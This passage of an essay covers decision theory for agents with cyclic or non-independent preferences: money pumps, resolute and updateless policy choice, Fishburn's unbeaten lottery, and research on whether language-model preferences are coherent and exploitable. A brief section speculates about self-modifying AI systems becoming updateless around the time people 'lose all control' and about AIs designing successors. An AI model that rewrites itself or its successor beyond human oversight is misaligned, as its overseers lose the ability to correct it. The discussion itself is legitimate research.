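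Holding the other branches fixed also causes problems when the agent has a choice in them. Wakker calls holding them fixed "committed updating" and argues that a resolute agent shouldn't do it. In Wakker's example, an agent has an even chance of reaching either of two branches. The numbers are each plan's scores under a standard model of people's attitudes to risk.

| Choice in the agent's branch | Other branch: even chance of $100 or nothing | Other branch: $40 for certain |
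|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 or nothing | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| $40 for certain | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to gamble in both branches. Now suppose the $112 gamble had never been available. An agent that still assumed it would gamble in the other branch would choose the $100 gamble, since 24.2 is more than 23.9. But the best remaining plan is to take $40 in both branches, which scores 25.7. Wakker therefore proposes "strategic updating", which scores each option together with the best choice that could accompany it in the other branch:

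$$V_E(R)=\max_C V(R,C).$$

Here R is the option in the branch the agent has reached, C is a choice in the other branch, and V is the agent's original score for the whole plan. Wakker proves that a resolute choice always has the highest score under this rule. But if the agent discovers the loss of the $112 gamble only on reaching its branch, Wakker thinks it reasonable to hold the other choice fixed, because the agent would have made that choice.

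Strategic updating isn't a complete substitute for choosing a policy, because it can fail when there are ties. In another of Wakker's examples, an agent likes X and Y equally but would most like an even chance of each, and it will choose between them after a coin toss. After either result, taking X looks ideal if the agent would have taken Y after the other. An agent that reasons separately about each result may therefore take X in both cases and not get the mixture it wanted. Wakker admits that readers may find such "vacuous promises" about a branch that did not occur unsatisfactory, and that they may count this against resolute choice itself. UDT1.1 avoids the failure because it selects a single policy that covers both results.

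Committed updating also affects whether an updateless agent would look coherent to an observer. Wakker reports a result by the economists Kim Border and Uzi Segal for preferences that change smoothly with the probabilities. As the agent's branch becomes less likely by its original beliefs, its preferences within that branch approach expected utility, because a very unlikely branch can change the whole prospect only slightly and a smooth ranking is almost linear over small changes. Late in a long life, an agent might therefore act almost as if it satisfied independence, even though its original preferences violated it. Wakker shows that this need not happen under strategic updating, where the agent's choice in its own branch can change what would have been best elsewhere.

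### Decision theory as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes separating two questions that FDT combines. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should bind their future selves to choices that may be irrational when the time comes. Schmied suggests making a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

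This would let a defender of FDT say that it was worth becoming someone who would take a box after seeing a bomb in it, without having to say that taking the box is rational. Similarly, in a money pump, an agent with cyclic preferences could have a good reason to commit itself to refusing C even if Gustafsson is right that refusing it is irrational.

Under commitment theory, Nesov's agent should pay if it made the great commitment before the game, even though it had no plan for Omega. Otherwise, it has no commitment to honour. Schmied doubts that McClennen's resolute choice covers situations the agent failed to anticipate, and regards plans as imperfect human substitutes for working out afresh what one should have committed to. Schmied considers Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory the academic theory closest to FDT. It tells agents to do as they would have bound themselves to do,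 but it still calls the resulting acts rational, which is the claim Schmied wants to avoid.

Schmied says that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT. This holds only if no prediction relies on what the agent was like before it made the commitment. Schmied thinks that is a safe assumption for people, whose earlier selves nobody has predicted accurately enough for it to matter. It is less safe for a computer program. In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail example, the researcher bases the prediction on an old copy of the system's code, which a later commitment can't affect. Schmied also sets aside how to reason about copies and predictions, treating it as a separate question for decision theory.

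Dai objected in a comment on Schmied's post that the proposal gives up too much. Dai cares more about what counts as rational than about making FDT's advice easier to accept, and doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational without first ruling out the simpler account that they should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that the proposal is mainly a way to start a conversation with sceptics. Schmied doesn't think it succeeds in the end, and argues in *Decision theory and metaphysics* that the full theory makes sense only with further claims about what exists.

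## How an agent with cyclic preferences could choose a policy

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying in the Upfront Money Pump by keeping to the choice it made from the full list of options, including those it has since given up. This protection can't come from refusing to update, because the pump has no chance event to update on. But the list of options does shrink as the offers are made. At the start the agent could end up with A⁻, B, C or A, and by the third offer only C and A are left. If it chooses again from the shorter list, it takes C, and an agent that foresees this pays at the first offer.

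UDT1.1 neither updates nor reconsiders, so it is easy to credit the wrong feature for its behavior. We can distinguish the two features by looking at agents that have only one of them.

| Agent | Money pump against independence | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and reconsiders | Pays the fee | Pays for A |
| Keeps its original probabilities but reconsiders | Pays nothing | Pays for A |
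| Updates but keeps to its plan | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The agent in the middle row scores policies by its original beliefs, but at each step it compares only the policies it can still carry out. As a ticket holder, it would therefore keep the gamble even if it decided again after the draw, so it has no reason to pay the fee. Scoring by original beliefs doesn't help against the cyclic pump, because there are no other possible worlds to include in the score.

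Dai's original formula, which picks an output only for the agent's current situation, would have this weakness if someone adapted it to cyclic preferences. At the third offer, an agent that takes its two refusals as given finds that accepting leads to C and refusing leads to A, so it accepts. The repaired version avoids this because it picks the whole policy at once.

The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* traces the problem to separability, which it likens to having no memory of the options one has turned down. The comparison is nearly right, but a sophisticated agent may remember every offer and still give those memories no weight. The post also describes an agent that refuses some trades it would like and ends up with a preferred outcome, but with cyclic preferences it isn't obvious which outcome that would be.

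### Why there is no best policy

Ordinary UDT scores every policy and returns the one with the highest score. No scores can represent cyclic preferences, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). Looking only for a policy that no other policy beats also fails, because A loses to C, C loses to B, B loses to A, and A⁻ loses to A.

A program that ignored this could do worse than get stuck. The usual way to find the best item on a list is to compare the best one so far with the next and keep the winner. Suppose the program considers refusing everything (A), then accepting the third offer (C), the second (B), and the first (A⁻). It compares A with C and keeps C, compares C with B and keeps B, and compares B with A⁻ and keeps A⁻, so it chooses to pay. These are the same three swaps as in the standard money pump, but they happen within the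 program's own search, without anyone offering it anything. If the list were in the opposite order, the program would settle on C.

So choosing a policy in advance doesn't by itself protect the agent. The guarantee proved earlier applies only to rules that never select a souring of another available option, and this search can select one.

### A rule that excludes only the soured option

The rule that *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the naive chooser, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, does better. It forbids an option X exactly when some available Y satisfies

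$$Y \succ X \quad\text{and}\quad \text{for every available } Z,\ \ X \succ Z \ \text{implies}\ Y \succ Z,$$

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". In other words, Y beats X and also beats everything that X beats.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and A⁻ | C | No, because C doesn't beat B |
| B | C | A and A⁻ | No, because neither A nor A⁻ beats C |
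| C | A and A⁻ | B | No, because B beats neither A nor A⁻ |
| A⁻ | B | A and C | Yes, because A also beats B |

The table assumes that the agent prefers C to A⁻. This is plausible because the agent already prefers C to A, and A⁻ is just A with less money, but it doesn't follow from the cycle itself. If the agent preferred A⁻ to C, then A⁻ would beat both B and C, and A would no longer exclude it, because A loses to C. The rule would then permit paying and forbid B instead. The rule still forbids A⁻ if the agent is indifferent between A⁻ and C or can't compare them, so it is enough that the agent doesn't prefer A⁻ to C. A designer who doesn't want to rely even on that can have the agent discard every souring first and apply the rule to what remains.

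Permitting A, B and C means permitting options that lose to another option on the list. Rabinowicz explains why this need not be a mistake. He treats a preference for C over A as a judgement about which is worthy of choice when only those two are available, and that judgement doesn't settle what is worthy of choice when B is also available.

His most extreme example has a hundred alternatives, compared in a hundred respects. For every alternative, another is better in ninety-nine respects, so an agent that prefers whichever alternative is better in most respects has a preference cycle of a hundred steps. The pattern is symmetrical, and many people would say that all hundred alternatives are equally worth choosing. It would be odd to conclude that a person facing all of them can't reasonably pick any.

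### A lottery that nothing beats

The Uncovered-Choice Rule leaves three options standing. An agent that can randomise, and whose preferences have strengths, can go further with a theory that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed, known as skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Instead of giving each option a number, the theory gives a number φ(X, Y) to each pair. The number is positive if the agent prefers X to Y, negative if it prefers Y to X, and larger the stronger the preference. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). For two lotteries p and q, one averages over every combination of results:

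$$\varphi(p,q)=\sum_{X}\sum_{Y} p(X)\,q(Y)\,\varphi(X,Y).$$

Expected utility is the special case where φ(X, Y) is u(X) − u(Y), which rules out cycles. The more general theory allows cycles, and preferences that fit it can violate independence as well as transitivity. But the minimax theorem for two-player games implies that for any finite set of options, there is some lottery over them that no other lottery over them beats.

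Take the case where all three preferences in the cycle have a strength of 1. Let a, b and c be the chances that a lottery p gives to A, B and C. Then

$$\varphi(p,A)=c-b,\qquad \varphi(p,B)=a-c,\qquad \varphi(p,C)=b-a.$$

If nothing beats p, none of these can be negative, so c is at least b, b is at least a, and a is at least c. This is possible only if each is one third, as in rock, paper, scissors and for the same reason.

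Now add A⁻. Suppose the missing money weakens it by 0.1 against every rival, so that φ(A, A⁻) = 0.1, φ(B, A⁻) = −0.9 and φ(C, A⁻) = 1.1. The equal lottery scores

$$\varphi(p,A^-)=\tfrac13(0.1-0.9+1.1)=0.1$$

against it, so the agent prefers the lottery to A⁻. Nor can any other unbeaten lottery include A⁻. The equal lottery ties with A, B and C, so against a lottery that gives A⁻ some chance w it scores 0.1w, which means that lottery loses. The agent therefore gives A⁻ no weight at all.

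When the preferences differ in strength, the chance of each option is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Suppose the coffee drinker's preference for three lumps over one is twice as strong as the preference for two over three or for one over two. The unbeaten lottery then gives two lumps half the time, and one lump or three lumps a quarter of the time each. Strengthening the preference for three lumps over one makes two lumps more likely, rather than three, which seems a reasonable compromise for somebody with conflicting preferences.

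To use the equal lottery in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent rolls a die before the first offer and follows the policy that leads to A, B or C. Updating now matters because the roll is a chance event. Suppose the die selects A and the agent has reached the third offer. If it updates on the roll, it compares A with C and prefers C. If it keeps its original probabilities, it compares the equal lottery with the one that switching would produce, which gives a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C. The two lotteries tie, so the agent has no preference for switching.

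That slightly weakens the objection that an agent refusing C must go against its own ranking of whole policies. The objection holds for policies without randomisation, which form the same cycle as the outcomes, but the agent prefers no policy to the equal lottery. However, a tie gives the agent no reason to keep A either, and if it switches, B beats its new lottery. It still has to avoid reconsidering, much as an agent with incomplete preferences needs a plan to break ties.

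An exploiter who offers only A, B and C can't stop the agent from choosing among them at random, since the agent can roll its own die. A program with no source of randomness can't use this method.

### What avoiding exploitation leaves open

An agent that wants only to avoid paying for what it could have kept for free may choose any of three policies.

| Policy in the Upfront Money Pump | Result | Preference it leaves unsatisfied |
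|---|---|---|
| Refuse all three offers | A | C over A |
| Refuse the first and accept the second | B | A over B |
| Refuse the first two and accept the third | C | B over C |

None of these is a souring of another, so the money pump gives no reason to choose between them. The agent needs another rule to decide which preference to override, which could be Fishburn's lottery, a habit of keeping what it has, or a fixed order for breaking ties. Two agents with the same preferences could add different rules and end up with different things after the same offers, yet both avoid being money-pumped. The added rule, rather than the cycle of preferences, determines whether the coffee drinker puts health or taste first on a given morning.

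Cyclic preferences leave a larger gap than preferences that violate only independence. The ticket holder can avoid the fee by choosing a policy in advance, and its ranking of prospects determines which policy to choose. An agent with cyclic preferences can also avoid the fee by choosing in advance, but its preferences don't determine which fee-avoiding policy to choose.

### Whoever sets the menu

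*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who is choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor wouldn't give up one rank for an extra $500 but would give up two for an extra $1,000, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts, so the professor has paid $60 by the time they are back with the original one.

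Suppose instead that the dean offers all three contracts at once, and that the professor's rule picks B when all three are available. If the dean removes C, which the professor wasn't going to sign anyway, the professor signs A, and the dean saves $500 in salary.

Any rule that picks a single contract has this result if it follows the professor's preferences when only two are left. Whichever of the three it picks, the professor prefers one of the others, and switches to that one when the third is removed. An agent with coherent preferences and no ties never switches this way, because removing an option it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its favourite.

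The dean has profited, but not through a money pump, since the professor paid nothing and holds the better of the two contracts that were available. To turn control of the menu into a pump, the dean has to charge for changing it. Suppose the dean offers, before the professor signs, to tear up contract C for $20. A professor who decides one step at a time expects to sign B if C stays and A if C is torn up, and prefers A to B by more than $20. So the professor pays, even though A was already available for free. A professor who compares whole policies refuses, because paying means signing A after losing $20, which is worse than signing A for free.

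Fishburn's lottery keeps even a professor who decides step by step from paying the fee. If the preferences are equally strong, the professor expects an even three-way lottery if C stays, and that lottery beats A minus $20 just as it beat A⁻. But the method doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump for such a professor, because every choice in that pump is between two options, so the lottery is never used.

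How a rule breaks ties also affects how easily someone can distort its results. If the professor picks at random from whatever the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits, the dean can print a second copy of contract A on different paper. That makes four permitted contracts and raises the chance of a full professorship from a third to a half. Under Fishburn's method, the two copies have a combined probability of a third, so the dean gains nothing by adding one.

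A policy chooser has a further defence if it isn't sure what the menu will be. Suppose A and C will certainly be on the desk, B has an even chance of being there, and the three preferences are equally strong. The professor can plan as follows:

- If B is missing, toss a coin between A and C.
- If B is there, take it two-thirds of the time, and take A or C one-sixth of the time each.

Averaged over both menus, this gives each contract a chance of one third, which is the unbeaten lottery. But when only A and C are available, the professor tosses a coin despite preferring C to A in isolation, because the plan also takes into account the case where B is available. If the chance of B is below a third, no plan can produce the equal lottery, and the best plan is to take B whenever it is there and C whenever it isn't. So the choice between two contracts depends on how likely the professor thought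 a third one was. If the professor half expected a contract to be missing, hiding it has less effect on a professor who chooses policies than on one who treats each menu as a new problem.

Choosing differently from different menus isn't always a defect. Rabinowicz discusses Howard Sobel's proposal that an agent's preference between A and C is what it would prefer on the assumption that one of them will happen. For another pair, the assumption is different, and the consequences the agent expects may be different too. If the proposal is extended to larger menus, the agent can always find something worth choosing, because its preferences don't cycle under any single assumption. The proposal explains some cycles well, but it doesn't fit the coffee drinker, who expects the same taste and the same sugar from each cup whatever else is on the tray.

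### The case for cyclic preferences

In "Exploiting Cyclic Preference" (2017), the philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks many people probably have cyclic preferences. He proposes a general approach to sequential choice that makes them immune to the newer money pumps, which foresight doesn't stop. If this approach works, it removes the main evidence that these people are making a mistake.

Bales (2017) concludes in *Expanding the bounds of rationality* that when an agent with nontransitive preferences loses money, we should by default condemn the agent's way of deciding rather than its preferences. The comparison between backward induction and policy choice gives this view some support, because the preferences are the same in both cases and only the agent that decides by backward induction loses money.

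Rabinowicz grants that a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences will pay, but he doesn't think this makes the preferences irrational, because an attitude can be well grounded and still cost its owner money. He compares the agent to a person who expects an attempt to brainwash them into being too sceptical about some hypothesis H. The person thinks the attempt has a one in five chance of working. They now think that H has a probability of 3/4 if it works, although they will then believe the probability is only 1/2.

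A bookmaker can make a certain profit from a person who might be brainwashed into having less confidence in H. The person pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if the brainwashing works. They also pay 15 for a bet that returns 20 if H is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing fails. If it works, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for 10, which now looks like a fair price to the person. They then gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second, for a net loss of 1. If the brainwashing fails, they lose the 1 they paid for the first bet. Yet few would say the person was wrong to distrust their later judgement.

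Unlike an agent who expects its judgement to get worse, an agent in a money pump keeps the same preferences throughout. Rabinowicz responds to this difference with the example of a couple who share their possessions but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. The wife swaps x for y, the husband swaps y for z, and the wife swaps z for x. If each swap costs a little, they end up where they began with less money, though neither has cyclic preferences and each swap is sensible for the person making it. Rabinowicz thinks one person's decisions at different times can be related in the same way. In his view, the ability to coordinate them is useful, like self-control, but lacking it isn't irrational. This defends cyclic preferences without relying on resoluteness, but it requires accepting that a rational person may knowingly pay for nothing. The comparison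 is also imperfect because the couple lose money through disagreement, while the agent's selves in a money pump all want the same things.

Critics sometimes object to cyclic preferences without appealing to trades. Someone offered A, B and C together seems unable to settle on one, because whichever they pick, they prefer another. This argument assumes that a preference between two options still governs the choice when a third is available. Rabinowicz denies that assumption, and the rules above don't rely on it.

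Some defenders say that an agent at the first offer can't have A for free, because it can't make its later self refuse B and C. They conclude that it does nothing wrong by buying A⁻. Gustafsson accepts this, but replies that only the agent's cyclic preferences prevent it from counting on its later self. An agent with coherent preferences can reason backwards through the same offers and lose nothing. He and Rabinowicz designed the pump in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* to avoid the usual doubts about backward induction.

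Backward induction leads to a loss when preferences are cyclic but not when they are coherent. Bales can answer that cyclic preferences don't lead to a loss either if the agent uses a suitable rule for choosing policies. The loss comes from the combination, so the money pump alone doesn't show whether the preferences or backward induction is at fault. Gustafsson argues that the preferences are at fault by appealing to separability, which requires the agent to decide at each step from what is left. A defender who rejects separability can keep the cyclic preferences, but they then govern a choice between two options only when the agent is sure that there was never going to be a third.

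## Whether a fixed policy would protect an AI system from exploitation

The proof that choosing a policy stops money pumps assumes that the agent foresaw the offers, started with beliefs good enough to plan from, and carries out the policy. A real AI system could violate all three assumptions.

### Offers, beliefs and lapses

Suppose a system with cyclic preferences holds A, and its original beliefs assign zero probability to anyone offering it a trade. According to those beliefs, every policy is certain to leave it with A, including the policy of accepting every offer. The rule against sourings therefore excludes no policy, and the system needs another way to choose among them. If it chooses by the preferences it has when an offer arrives, the standard money pump works and leaves it with A⁻.

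A fixed prior can cause a loss even if the system has foreseen everything. Suppose a system is almost certain that it will meet a stranger who asks for $10 and gives nothing back. It initially sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will instead meet a patron, who gives $20,000 to any system that would pay the stranger. A policy of paying is then worth 0.001 × $20,000 − 0.999 × $10, or about $10, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. When the stranger asks, the system knows that it hasn't met the patron, but it still scores its policies by its original beliefs, so it pays. A system that updated would keep its money. If no such patron ever existed, the first system has lost $10 without any real chance of a gain. The proof still holds, because by the system's own beliefs paying isn't a souring of refusing.

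Even rare lapses can make paying the exploiter better than refusing for the ticket holder whose preferences violate independence. It refuses to pay the $1,000 fee because it plans to keep its gamble if the ticket wins. Suppose it will lapse with probability e and take the certain million instead. Keeping the gamble scores 6 and swapping it scores 4, so refusing the fee scores 6 − 2e, while paying it scores 5.994. If the system lapses more than 0.3 percent of the time, paying is better by its own ranking. At a lapse rate of 28 percent, it would do better to pay any fee up to about $93,000.

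Current systems lapse far more often than 0.3 percent of the time, at least when they make promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests agents built on language models in chats with several people. An agent promises to do something when a condition arises, which happens after a short or a long gap. Without interference, a Llama model dropped 61 percent of its promises after the short gap and 67 percent after the long one. For gpt-6-luna, the figures were 44 and 28 percent, rising to 63 and 54 percent when someone with no right to cancel the promise sent a message about it. A promise to a person isn't the same as a policy of refusing trades, but the result suggests that an exploiter could attack the policy itself, for example by telling the system that its plan no longer applies. Several of the models did better when instructed to consult the person they had made the promise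 to.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do things their deployment gives them no means to do. A system that forgets everything between sessions could make the same mistake when it adopts a policy. It might trade its egg for the album, expecting to remember later that it had held the egg, and then have no record of this when it is offered A⁻.

### Planning with limited time

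A system can avoid being money-pumped by keeping a record of every position it has held and refusing any souring of one, as Thornley's agent with the egg does. Over 40 offers, this takes at most 820 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible sequence of acceptances and refusals would mean considering more than a trillion. If refusing is always free, the record protects even a system with cyclic preferences. Such a system stops at B in the standard pump and refuses A⁻ straight away in the Upfront Money Pump.

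Relying on the record works less well than following a full policy. A ticket holder that relies on it refuses to pay the fee but can still swap the winning ticket for the million, which leaves it with a plan it ranks below paying. The record can also forbid sensible purchases. Suppose a system sells a spare server for $500, another server fails the next day, and the buyer wants $510 to return the first. Buying it back would leave the system where it began but $10 poorer, so the record rules it out. A policy chosen in advance could have allowed the purchase, because selling the server and buying it back only after a failure is a good plan. A system that relies on the record therefore has to decide when news justifies an exception, which requires some of the planning that the record was meant to avoid.

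In theory, an agent can never choose a policy too early, because a complete policy already covers whatever the agent might learn. But a limited system can plan only for what it has thought of. If it commits to refusing every change to its hosting contract, it will be safe from money pumps, but it will also reject an offer of the same service for $1,000 less. Early commitments can also conflict. Two AI buyers who could share a gain of $100 get nothing if each has already committed to accepting no less than $60.

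*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls a commitment premature if the agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would change its path. Its experiments measured how agents settle but didn't directly observe one rejecting a correction, so they don't show how much harm early commitment does. Designers already face a milder form of this choice. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts agents that write a whole plan and revise it only when they hit an obstacle with agents that decide again after every observation. A system that needs to avoid money pumps can combine the two approaches by replanning at any time while always keeping its record of past positions.

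### Whether advanced AI must avoid exploitation

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility, because a system that doesn't could be exploited, and developers would fix or abandon exploitable systems. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides this argument into three claims and rejects them all: that violating any of the axioms of expected utility theory makes a system exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility would help people predict what it does.

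The first claim fails because nobody has a money pump for continuity, only a weaker scheme in which an agent pays a fixed fee to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Bales thinks that an advanced system might well accept such a fee. A system designed to promote wellbeing could regard infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and so pay something to avoid any chance of it. That wouldn't make it easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would ask whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of the £100 had a better chance of producing infinite value. The third claim fails because any series of actions fits some utility function, so predictions require further assumptions about what the system wants.

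His argument against the second claim starts with company boards. Three directors who each have coherent preferences can produce a preference cycle by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, so either the danger of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

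Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To run a money pump, an exploiter must know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Such an exploiter could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which also work on agents with coherent preferences. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports one such weakness in leading language models, whose choices depend on how the options are presented.

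A coherent agent can even lose money in a repeated game whose rules it knows. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a predictor who offers a choice of two boxes. The predictor puts a debt of $1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. An agent following causal decision theory treats the contents as settled. Whatever it believes about them, it expects at least one box to be worth $1 or more on average, so it plays and loses $1 every round. An agent that compared policies, and counted the prediction among each policy's results, would decline. Casper suggests that even very capable systems might keep such weaknesses because these would rarely matter outside adversarial situations.

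Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. A system could spend the effort of making its preferences coherent on something else, such as understanding financial markets better, and exact expected utility calculations are intractable unless the system describes the world coarsely. Bales adds another drawback, for an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it gives its successor a coherent ranking with A above C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. The first system prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for something worse.

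Policy choice reduces that last drawback. The first system could pass on its preferences unchanged, along with a rule against sourings to keep the successor safe. Bales mentions Garrabrant's argument in a footnote but doesn't explore this option. He concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. That forecast is reasonable for the money pumps themselves. But if a simple rule is enough to avoid sure losses, the same pressure could leave a system's preferences as incoherent as before.

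### Whether AI systems would become updateless

When a reader asked Garrabrant whether learned systems would be updateless, he answered "probably not at the time that we lose all control". He thought updatelessness was more likely in systems that understand their own workings and can easily modify themselves, and said these might quickly reach a design they would not want to change. He added that they might not, but that the arguments that such systems will develop a utility function are equally good arguments that they will become updateless.

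The way training works gives the forecast some support. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that came before a reward. In counterfactual mugging, the system receives the prize only after heads, when it has taken no action that training could strengthen, and it receives no reward for paying after tails. Such training would therefore tend to remove the habit of paying. A process that ran many whole systems through both results and kept the richest would instead favour the ones that pay.

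Self-modification might produce only a partial form of UDT. An updating system that rewrites itself has a reason to make its successor judge policies by the beliefs the system holds at the time of the rewrite, but no reason to restore beliefs it has given up. The successor would pay Omega if the coin toss came after the rewrite and refuse if the toss came before. Bales also doubts that advanced systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

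Protection from money pumps doesn't depend on this forecast. An exploited system loses money within a single series of trades, so ordinary training on such trades could teach it to refuse them.

### How coherent language models' preferences are

The best-known evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, averaged the answers and fitted a utility with random noise to every outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. The larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the possible results, as independence requires. When asked open questions, such as which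 painting they would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

A low rate of cycles isn't much protection against someone looking for one. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of half a percent would mean about 100,000 cycles. Many of these may involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, in which case an exploiter could charge only a little for each trade.

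Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute the assumption that a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models with downloadable weights four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. If a model with one noisy ranking picks X over Y 80 percent of the time and Y over Z 90 percent of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 90 percent of the time. The models broke this pattern too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

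This is a stricter test than counting cycles. A model that picked X over Z only 70 percent of the time would fail it without having a cycle, so the result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. But some of the failures were cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

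Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, one model behaved as if it had nearly five rankings and another as if it had only one.

A mixture like this could make a model exploitable even though every ranking in it is coherent. Suppose a model has three equally likely rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It would accept each trade in the standard money pump under two of the three rankings. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it accepts all three trades with probability 8/27, or about 30 percent. To avoid ever completing the pump, it only needs to draw one ranking at the start and keep it, because under any single ranking it would refuse one of the trades.

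Mixtures don't explain everything either. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The model favours the choice implied by one ranking on every pair | 36 |
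| It makes that choice at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings fits the choices | 13 |

Reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking, or how it departed from a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging over all 12 sets hid this, so four of the five models appeared to have stable and almost identical rankings. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the order of options, so it may make models look more consistent than they are in a single conversation.

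If a model's choices depend on the order in which options are listed, an exploiter would need only two options rather than a cycle of three. They could offer Y for X with the options in the order that favours Y, then reverse the order and offer X back for a small fee. It is unclear how well this would work on the best current systems, because Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first word the model would produce, before it could reason.

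Evidence also suggests that more capable models are more consistent when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But a model's measured preferences may not affect everything it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies only whether success at a task brings an outcome the model ranks high or low, and reports a gap between what models prefer and how well they work.

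### What researchers have not tested directly

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can be money-pumped, which means led through a series of trades into paying for something it already had. The nearest work, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), tests beliefs instead. It looks for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each seem fair to an agent but together guarantee a loss. One check is whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of the same event. If it gives 60 percent for one and 50 percent for the other, a bookmaker can sell it a $1 bet on the first for 60 cents and buy a $1 bet on the second from it for 50 cents. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 10 cents whatever happens. The paper calculates this loss from the model's stated probabilities, but a model that saw both bets together might refuse them.

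There also doesn't seem to be a test of whether models act updatelessly. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* finds that models from early 2026 leave the $1,000 behind in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where box B is closed. But the agent in that version has seen nothing that bears on the prediction, so it has nothing to refuse to update on, and several theories that do update give the same answer. The models also only described what they would do. A proper test would show a model the unfavourable result of a coin toss and then check whether it gave up something it was working to obtain.

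Evidence on whether agents keep to their plans is better, though still indirect. According to *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that are coherent in a single exchange can drift from their commitments over a longer one. The most detailed experiment involves contracts.

### Keeping a contract when the other party can see the plan

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) use resolute choice to argue that an AI agent should keep its contracts even if nobody will punish it for breaking them. For example, a contract might bring a customer and a supplier $50 each if both keep it. Once the supplier has delivered, the customer could withhold the final $70 payment, which would leave the customer with $120 and the supplier with a $20 loss.

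A customer that decides step by step will withhold payment once the goods arrive. A supplier who foresees this won't sign, so both get nothing. A resolute customer chooses its plan first, and the supplier sees the plan before deciding. The supplier signs only if the plan is to pay, in which case the customer gets $50 instead of nothing. The customer therefore plans to pay, and does so even after the goods have arrived.

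The argument requires the supplier to know which plan the customer has adopted. If the plan is hidden, it can't affect whether the supplier signs, and the best plan is to sign and then withhold the payment. A resolute customer would carry out that plan just as faithfully. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that the other party could learn an agent's plan from its past conduct, or that one AI agent could simulate another.

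Even a visible plan doesn't rule out small breaches. If the customer plans to withhold only $30, the supplier still expects to gain $20 and signs, while the customer gets $80. Sajja and Zimmermann acknowledge this and conclude that agents may also need outside incentives, such as the prospect of dealing with each other again. They extend the argument to a supplier who might also cheat. The best plan is then to keep the contract only as long as the other side does, but this may not deter a breach near the end, when little is left to withhold.

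A money pump with fixed offers does not require visibility, which could even harm the agent. Someone who could read the agent's original beliefs could look for an offer to which it had given no weight.

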